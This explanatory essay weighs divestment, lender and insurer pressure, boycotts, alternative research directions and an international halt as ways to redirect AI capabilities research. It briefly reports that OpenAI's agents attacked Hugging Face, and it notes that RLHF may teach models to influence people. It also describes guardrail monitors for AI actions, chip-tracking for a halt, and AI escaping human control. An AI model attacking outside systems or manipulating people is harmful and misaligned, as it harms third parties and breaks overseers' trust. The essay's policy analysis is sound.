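Coal companies were unusually vulnerable to losing outside funding because mines and power stations need a lot of money at the start and take decades to repay it. Companies that can fund new projects from their own profits have little need for lenders.

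### When expensive capital makes a company dirtier

A company that has trouble raising money may also change its behavior for the worse. Suppose a steelmaker can replace an old furnace with a cleaner one that costs $100 million today and earns $200 million ten years from now. At a cost of capital of 6%, those earnings are worth $112 million today, so the new furnace is a good investment. At 8% they are worth only $93 million, so the steelmaker keeps the old furnace.

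Hartzmark and Shue (2026) report evidence for this problem in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, which compares changes in companies' cost of capital with changes in their emissions. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, when a high-emission company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tonnes for every $1 million of sales. Low-emission companies, many of them insurers or software companies with very little pollution to cut, showed no significant response.

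Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors who judge companies by percentage cuts in emissions. The average high-emission company emits 257 times as much per dollar of sales as the average low-emission one, so a 1% cut by the first reduces emissions per dollar of sales by more than twice as much as a 100% cut by the second.

This seems to conflict with Green and Vallee's finding that coal companies polluted less after banks left. This may be partly because Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions per dollar of sales. A company that shrinks can emit less in total and still become dirtier by that measure. The companies also had different options. A steelmaker can choose between a clean furnace and a dirty one, but a company that can't afford to maintain a coal power station can close it, not make it clean.

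An AI company with less money would face a similar choice between quick returns and long-term work. It might put off training its next model, which is what opponents of capabilities research want. But it might cut safety research first, because customers would notice a missing product sooner than a missing safety test.

### Where the withdrawn money went

Divestment can redirect a technology only if the money that leaves one field pays for work in another. Buying shares in a wind power company usually doesn't fund its work, because the money goes to the previous owner of the shares unless the company is issuing new ones. Selling shares in a coal company likewise takes no money from the company.

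Loans fund companies directly, but banks can move their lending abroad. Cojoianu and colleagues found evidence that banks in countries with more divestment pledges and strict environmental policies lent more to foreign oil and gas companies. This is displacement, as when GM crop research moved from Europe to North Carolina.

Banks that made broad climate commitments gave new credit to low-emission companies, but high-emission companies did not pollute less, according to research by Kacperczyk and Peydró that Green and Vallee cite. Green and Vallee also suggest that some electricity companies borrowed to move away from coal, which most bank policies allowed. This would explain why the policies reduced borrowing by mining companies more than by power companies.

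None of these studies measured research, and a company's own pollution doesn't show how useful its products are. An insurer can count as green because it pollutes little, even if it contributes nothing to clean energy, while a wind turbine factory may pollute more because it uses a lot of steel and electricity. Divestment may therefore have helped inventors of clean technology in ways these studies could not detect, but there is no good evidence that it did.

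### How the leading AI companies pay for their work

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blames mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. So customers now pay almost all of Anthropic's operating costs.

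Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these sums are about three times the commitments due within 12 months, but only a quarter of the total. Anthropic can therefore ignore hostile investors for some time, but it will need investors' money later unless its profits grow enormously.

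OpenAI needs outside money now. In the third quarter it had $10 billion in revenue and about $13.5 billion in operating losses, so it spent more than twice what it took in. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. In September it tried to raise $30 billion from private investors, then lowered the target to $20 billion. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and a month later it was still looking for the rest. Even the full $20 billion would cover only about six months of its expected cash use in 2027.

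Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could withstand a withdrawal of investment much more easily. They pay for most of their AI spending with profits from advertising, cloud computing, software and online shopping, and lenders consider them very safe. SpaceX, which owns another leading AI developer, raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

### Would anyone miss the investors who left?

Investors have already refused money to OpenAI, but for financial reasons rather than on principle. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they object to the company's spending and unclear finances. AI shares have also fallen, partly because investors expect stricter regulation now that Democrats have won control of Congress. A campaign that makes regulation more likely may therefore discourage investors more than one that appeals to their conscience.

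Investors who withhold money from one AI company can put it into another. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

Anthropic's share sale also illustrates how other buyers replace those who refuse. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on sale for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If all of them had refused on principle, Anthropic would probably have had little trouble finding replacements, because the shares sold for $83 and the next buyers paid $111.50 when trading opened. Enthusiasm has since cooled, and by early December the company was worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than when it listed.

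The formula gives a similar answer even with assumptions that favour divestment. Suppose AI developers make up 30% of the stock market, their shares have a correlation of only 0.8 with the others, and investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to own them. (These figures are invented.) The cost of capital would rise by

0.06 × 0.30 × 0.1/0.9 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07 of a percentage point. On the $40 billion that OpenAI expects to need in 2027, this comes to about $29 million a year. OpenAI loses more than that every five hours.

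### Lenders, chip suppliers and insurers

Pressure on lenders looks more promising than pressure on shareholders, because companies often borrow to build AI data centres, which, like coal power stations, cost billions before they earn anything. Oracle and CoreWeave, for example, have taken on large debts to build data centres for OpenAI. A smaller builder that relies on a few banks could lose a project if those banks refused to lend.

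The coal policies worked because the banks that adopted them had arranged most of the industry's debt. A comparable AI campaign would have to persuade banks to give up one of their fastest-growing businesses. Even if the banks agreed, private credit funds and governments in the Gulf could replace some of the money, and the largest technology companies could buy or finance the data centres themselves. Construction might therefore move from small borrowers to rich companies.

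Chip suppliers are a narrower bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI systems, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. If either refused to supply a developer, the developer would have few alternatives. But neither has much reason to refuse. DuPont gave up only a tiny market when it stopped supplying jaw implant makers, whereas Nvidia earns most of its revenue from AI and has promised to invest billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A government could force suppliers to refuse, for instance through export controls, but a campaign that could win such a law would not need to persuade the suppliers.

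Insurers that have no sympathy for a campaign can still refuse to cover a technology if they think they can't estimate its risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions would mostly affect companies that use AI, which might then buy less of it or demand more reliable systems. Fear of losing insurance affected how cosmetics makers tested their products, but insurers have less influence over an AI developer rich enough to pay claims itself.

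### Shareholder votes and customer boycotts

Voting works best when a campaign can persuade other shareholders. In 2021 a small investment fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil while owning about 0.02% of the shares, because large pension funds and asset managers voted with it. ExxonMobil remained an oil company, and three years later it bought Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

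Shareholders have had less success with AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, put forward a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, which is a high share for one that management opposed. The federation had asked for information rather than a change in research.

At several leading AI developers, outside shareholders could not force a change even if they all agreed. The founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic, before it went public, gave a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors. These arrangements, meant partly to protect the companies' missions from investors who only want profit, also protect managers from investors who want more caution. An investor may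 have more influence before investing. In OpenAI's unfinished funding round, for example, a large investor could ask for conditions, though a rival investor may offer the same money without any.

Customers can withdraw money too. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president had donated to a group that supports President Trump. The campaign grew at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Many people removed ChatGPT from their phones, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

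The boycott succeeded for people who objected to OpenAI's conduct, since it rewarded a competitor for behaving differently. It did much less for opponents of capabilities research, because the customers moved to a company that does the same research. If customers chose chatbots by how safe they were, companies would have a reason to compete on safety, but they could do so while making their models more capable.

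## What could replace research on AI capabilities

Opponents of AI capabilities research have no alternative to offer that is as obvious as wind power was for opponents of nuclear power. Once turbines worked, wind could supply the same electricity. Customers who left ChatGPT for Claude only switched from one general-purpose AI system to another.

Wind power had four advantages as a replacement for nuclear power. It served the same buyers. Danish workshops could sell small turbines to a few farmers long before wind power could supply much of a national grid. Turbines became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. Finally, improving turbines did not improve reactors. This last advantage matters for AI, because work on an alternative may itself produce more capable systems.

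### Safety research

Safety research includes studying what happens inside AI models, testing them for dangerous behaviour and controlling agents that might not follow instructions. People who train AI models could move into it fairly easily because they already have many of the skills, whereas a reactor engineer had to learn aerodynamics to design a wind turbine blade.

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, lists donations of about $540 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The estimates are rough, include some double counting, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Still, $1.8 billion is about 0.25% of what Amazon, Microsoft,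 Google and Meta expect to invest in 2026.

Much of this money depends on the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which the digest expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that other major donors also have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. A campaign that made AI companies less valuable could therefore reduce funding for safety research. Opponents of nuclear power did not have this problem, because the Danish turbine builders did not depend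 on profits from reactors.

Safety research also has different buyers, mainly AI developers and governments. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records cannot use a study of model behaviour instead. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the company brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, to help investigate. In terms of directed technical change, safety and capabilities are closer to complements, like brakes and cars, than to substitutes. Companies that stopped building more powerful models would have less commercial reason to pay for safety research.

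### Systems built for one task

Some AI systems do only one job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot write software or plan a cyberattack. Other systems forecast the weather or look for tumours in scans. Such systems can meet important needs without coming close to the general abilities that opponents of advanced AI fear, and a company can start selling one once the system helps a few customers.

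But a specialised system often has to compete with a general-purpose one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general model costs $10 billion to develop and is useful for 1,000 kinds of work, which is $10 million for each kind. A company that spends $50 million on a system for one kind of work has to make it much better than the general model, or much cheaper to run. A law that restricted general models but not specialised ones would help such companies, just as the ban on CFCs helped the makers of substitutes.

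It can also be hard to tell whether a system is specialised. According to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026), Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million in April to build models that forecast geopolitical and market events. Forecasting is one task, but predicting wars and elections requires a great deal of knowledge about the world.

No published total separates investment in specialised systems from other investment in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, which includes both.

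### Scientist AI

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build what he calls Scientist AI, an AI system without goals of its own. LawZero started with $30 million and 15 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation.

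In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more, up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). The sum is large for a nonprofit, but OpenAI expects to use that much cash about every two days. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued that it would strengthen the country's own AI capacity. Japan similarly paid for solar research because it wanted a secure energy supply, so a government may fund an alternative without sharing the campaigners' main concern.

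#### How it would work

A chatbot that learns from human writing may pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive, and training it to please people may teach it to influence them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose central part, the Predictor, only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

Before training, software would separate claims from facts. If someone wrote online that a drug cures cancer, the software would record who made the claim and when. The Predictor would then have to explain why the person wrote it, and the drug's effectiveness is only one possible reason. It would likewise treat writing about wanting power or fearing death as evidence about people instead of behaviour to imitate.

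The Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from these records. It can answer immediately or first average over several possible explanations. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it should not learn to favor answers that change the world in a particular way.

A guardrail would check the Predictor's answers, or actions proposed by another AI system, before they take effect. It compares the odds of harm with and without the action and blocks the action if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a set limit. Suppose an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%:

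ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3

With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to underestimate it on ten questions, and each mistake independently had a 10% chance, the probability of making all ten would be one in ten billion. Mistakes with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training favours coordinated mistakes.

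#### What remains uncertain

The design is incomplete because the 2026 paper lists what the software that separates claims from facts must do but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or harm caused by people who misuse the system.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a rather promotional article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would monitor other companies' AI systems, including Claude and Gemini. In that role, Scientist AI would supplement general-purpose AI rather than replace it.

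Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor could also become part of an agent. A user could ask it which of 1,000 plans was most likely to succeed and have another program carry out that plan. A very accurate Predictor would make agents more capable, even if it had no goals itself.

### AI that assists workers

Daron Acemoglu is mainly concerned about jobs and wages, not the loss of human control. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that companies invest too little in AI that extends people's judgment, helps them learn or gives them new tasks. According to MIT Sloan, much corporate AI use today aims to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. A hospital, for example, could use AI to do nurses' paperwork and then employ fewer nurses. It could instead use AI to help nurses recognise rare complications, so that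 they could take on work that once required a doctor.

The three economists blame the incentives of companies and developers, path dependence and a widespread belief in automation. Their nine proposals include public investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise. Tony Ditta reports that Acemoglu, in a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, also wanted the public to have a say in the direction of technology. Acemoglu thought taxes and subsidies would sometimes be too weak, and that governments should ban the most harmful products.

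AI that assists workers serves the same buyers as automation and already has a market, since many programmers use AI assistants. But most of these assistants run on general-purpose models. A better model makes the assistant more useful and the worker easier to replace, so a company can start by assisting its workers and later replace them. Policies that favour assistance may protect jobs without slowing capabilities research.

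### Defensive technologies

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The idea is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace. Suppose that in 10 years it will be easy to make a dangerous virus, but a good defence will take 12. People will be unprotected for two years. Delaying both technologies by five years would leave the same two-year gap, but developing the defence three years sooner would close it.

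Defensive technologies include air filters that remove viruses, faster ways to make vaccines, and software that repairs security flaws. Hospitals and banks would buy many of them even if nobody were worried about AI. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include biosecurity and cybersecurity.

AI can help defend computers, but a model that finds flaws for programmers to repair can also find them for attackers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits. One of its suggested questions is whether developers can improve a model's ability to detect attacks and protect computers much more than its ability to break into them.

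Some threats may favour the attacker whatever researchers do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that heavy investment in defence would be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. A defence against viruses or hackers would also do little about an AI system that escaped human control by some other route.

### How the candidates compare

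| Candidate | Same buyers as general-purpose AI? | Can it sell early in a small market? | Does it get cheaper with use? | Does it avoid advancing general capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No, mostly developers and governments | Yes, as testing and monitoring | Partly, for tests and software tools | Sometimes |
| Systems built for one task | For some tasks | Yes | Often | Mostly |
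| Scientist AI | Unclear, since it would start as a guardrail | Probably, but no product exists yet | Unknown | No, if people use it inside agents |
| AI that assists workers | Yes | Yes, it already does | Yes | Rarely |
| Defensive technologies | No, they meet other needs | Yes | Often | Yes for air filters, less so for AI that finds security flaws |

None of the candidates has all four advantages of wind power. The more useful an alternative is to people who buy AI, the less separate it tends to be from capabilities research. People pay for general-purpose AI because it can do many things, so an alternative that satisfied all these buyers would need many of the same abilities. Air filters are a safe choice for a campaign to promote, but they would not replace AI for any of its buyers.

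Of the possible replacements, AI systems built for one task are the most similar to wind power. They could take over some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as drug discovery, but not others. Wind power also began by replacing a small part of what large power stations supplied. But general-purpose AI is improving much faster than reactors did in the 1980s, so a specialised product has less time to find its first customers.

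### When safety research improves capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that also made AI more useful. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They ask people to compare pairs of its answers, then train a second model to give each answer a score, r. The scores predict which answer a person would prefer:

Probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

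If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

Paul Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017 to help AI systems learn goals that people find hard to write down. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When they had to use only the information in a given text, the trained models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, which appeared later that year and set off a race among companies to build better chatbots.

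Without RLHF, companies would probably have found another way to make models follow instructions, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole race to safety research. RLHF may also have created new risks. Bengio and colleagues point out that it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them, which could teach a model to influence people instead of informing them.

Progress on safety is also hard to measure separately from progress on capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' general capability, scored on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with their results on safety tests. The more capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, though the link was much weaker on a test for social bias. A company could improve its truthfulness score just by training a larger model.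 If a foundation or government paid for "safety" on the basis of such scores, some of the money would go to capabilities research.

Some research improves AI capabilities but helps safety much more, so overlap between the two is not always a reason to reject a project. A method that makes models controllable, for example, may be worth developing even if it also makes them slightly more capable. But a campaign that asks only for "more safety research" leaves companies free to choose the kinds that also improve their products.

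#### Removing one skill from a model

Developers can also steer capabilities research away from particular skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to a report in The Next Web that month, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

The model's predecessor had scored 33%. The new model's score was 48 points higher, and it would have been 57.5 points higher if Moonshot had not removed material from the training data, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which the company did not want to give up. Moonshot has also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so others can train it on the missing material.

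The case is nevertheless a useful example because a company accepted a lower score on a valuable skill and still released a competitive product. But while removing data can make progress less dangerous, it doesn't move researchers to other work.

### The dispute over steering AI

Acemoglu and Johnson believe that societies can redirect AI as they redirected energy. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that people often turn down technologies that look profitable or powerful. In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, she pointed out that countries have barely tried to improve people genetically, even though doing so might make those countries more competitive and they haven't agreed by treaty to hold back. Charlie Harrison, who has studied protests against several technologies, thinks that protesters sometimes contributed to such refusals. He accepts that a very useful technology may spread eventually,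 but argues that even a temporary delay could be valuable.

Joshua Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that companies and governments choose the direction of technology, but in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* he rejects two of their assumptions about AI. The first is that automation with AI brings only small gains in productivity. Gans replied that AI tools had already made some programmers up to 50% more productive, and that companies rarely reorganise their work for a small gain. The second is that employers ignore the long-term value of experienced workers. Gans had seen no evidence that they do. AI has become much more capable since he wrote, which strengthens his first objection but also means that employers can automate more jobs.

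Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, disputes the history in *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu and Johnson blame textile machines for stagnant wages in early industrial Britain, but wages rose rapidly in China and Bangladesh when they adopted similar machines. Acemoglu and Johnson also count the telegraph as a technology that created work, although it replaced messengers. Smith found no example in the book of a government or union pushing a company to choose a different technology to benefit workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which inventions will help workers. Some experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew.

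Smith would rather change how a country shares its income, for example by taxing profits from capital and subsidising wages. A wage subsidy already gives companies a reason to develop technologies that will let them hire more people, provided they can predict which ones will. He argues that if companies cannot predict this, a panel of officials will not predict it any better.

Others have raised the problem of prediction since the 2026 paper appeared. Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology affects jobs through millions of business decisions that no government controls. Even Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy*, which defends Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist, calls his proposals too vague.

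These objections are strong against a plan to sort AI products by their effect on wages, but they do not show that governments cannot redirect research at all. Patents on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol, though in that case chemists could say exactly which molecules were CFCs. Officials would find it much harder to decide whether an AI product is "pro-worker", because the same product may assist one employee and replace another. Opponents of capabilities research would also need a rule that can identify the work they want to stop. Regulators can count chips and test models for specific dangerous skills, but neither measure separates safe research from dangerous research very well.

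The expected profits also make AI harder to redirect than most of the technologies that Grace and Harrison consider. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but several AI companies depend almost entirely on their models. Expected profits can still fall, as they did for nuclear power when electricity demand weakened. A campaign is most likely to succeed when companies already doubt the return on their investment.

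### Military demand and Chinese competitors

Military rivalry gives governments a reason to support capabilities research even when voters oppose it. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) found that American Defense Department contracts for AI had a potential value of $90.7 billion in 2026, up from $4.3 billion in 2024, and made up 98.9% of the federal total. Potential value is the most the contracts could be worth, not annual spending. A change in consumers' preferences would not affect the increase.

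Governments also fear that a halt at home would move the lead abroad. Smith similarly warns that Chinese companies would not have to wait for American officials to review their technology. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led one independent ranking of models with public weights.

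How much an American halt would help China depends on why the gap is so small. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies are six months behind and the United States stops for a year. If the Chinese companies continue at the same speed, they catch up after six months and are six months ahead when the halt ends. But they may advance partly by copying American methods or training on the output of American models. If they move at half the speed when they have nothing new to copy, they need the full year to catch up.

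The gap between American and Chinese companies shows that Chinese companies could take over much of the research if American companies stopped. How quickly they would do so is unclear, because they have never had to advance without American companies ahead of them. If the halt lasted several years, China would take the lead even if its companies advanced more slowly. A national halt is therefore likely to move research abroad unless other countries join it or cannot get enough chips.

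### Could countries agree to a halt?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want countries to prepare for an international halt to advanced AI development before they agree on whether to impose one. They call the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring technology an "Off Switch". Governments would track the specialised chips needed to train advanced models, so that if they decided to stop, they could check that nobody was secretly continuing. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades while researchers learn to build advanced AI safely.

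Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. The United States could try to win the race through a national project, leave development to companies with little regulation, or live in a world where countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They consider all three too dangerous, but they admit that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

The usual objection is that each country would want to cheat. The United States and China each worry that the other could gain a decisive advantage by continuing alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could sustain a halt on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt.

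#### A model of the race

In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The value of winning safely is 1, and the cost of a catastrophe is C. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If one country is pausing, the other also prefers to pause when

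C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, L is a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about the race. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, this gives

1/0.15 × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

A pause can therefore last if a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. But it still requires trust, because if one country is racing, the other prefers to race too unless C is above about 8.9. The formulas give different results when one country is well ahead.

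| Cost of a catastrophe (value of winning = 1) | Equal countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

American and Chinese models are close in capability, so the situation resembles the case of equally matched countries. In that case, fear of being overtaken is strongest, and two countries that would both prefer a pause may still race because neither trusts the other. Inspections and chip monitoring could help by letting each country see what the other is doing.

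Greater uncertainty about the race makes a pause more likely. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal countries both pause whenever C is above about 2.2, whether or not they trust each other, because racing gives them less of an advantage. A smaller winner's advantage also makes a pause more likely, because countries then have less to fear from losing.

#### How far the argument goes

The result depends heavily on how dangerous political leaders think superintelligence is. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. If leaders believed that racing carried a 5% risk, the same formula would require C to exceed 2.9, not 1.6, for equal countries to sustain a pause. The paper cites evidence of rising public concern, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But voters' worries do not necessarily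 change how a president judges the risk of falling behind China.

The model's assumptions also favor a pause. A country that pauses can still win the race, and the pause removes the whole risk of catastrophe. In reality, researchers might spend decades on the problem without solving it, as Barnett and Scher warn, and both countries would go without the benefits in the meantime. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. For example, more than two countries may take part, and leaders facing an election may care more about the next few years than about their country's long-term interest. The model leaves out the companies that do most of the research.

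The paper therefore refutes the claim that countries must always prefer to race, but it does not show that the United States and China are ready to stop. It seems most useful as a guide to what would make a halt easier: agreement about the danger, ways to check on rivals, and a smaller reward for winning.

An international halt could also make alternatives more attractive, because companies would no longer lose customers to a rival with a more capable general model. Alternatives could in turn make a halt easier to keep, much as good substitutes for CFCs helped governments agree to stricter limits. If people could get better medicines and useful software from specialised systems, they would give up less by not building superintelligence.
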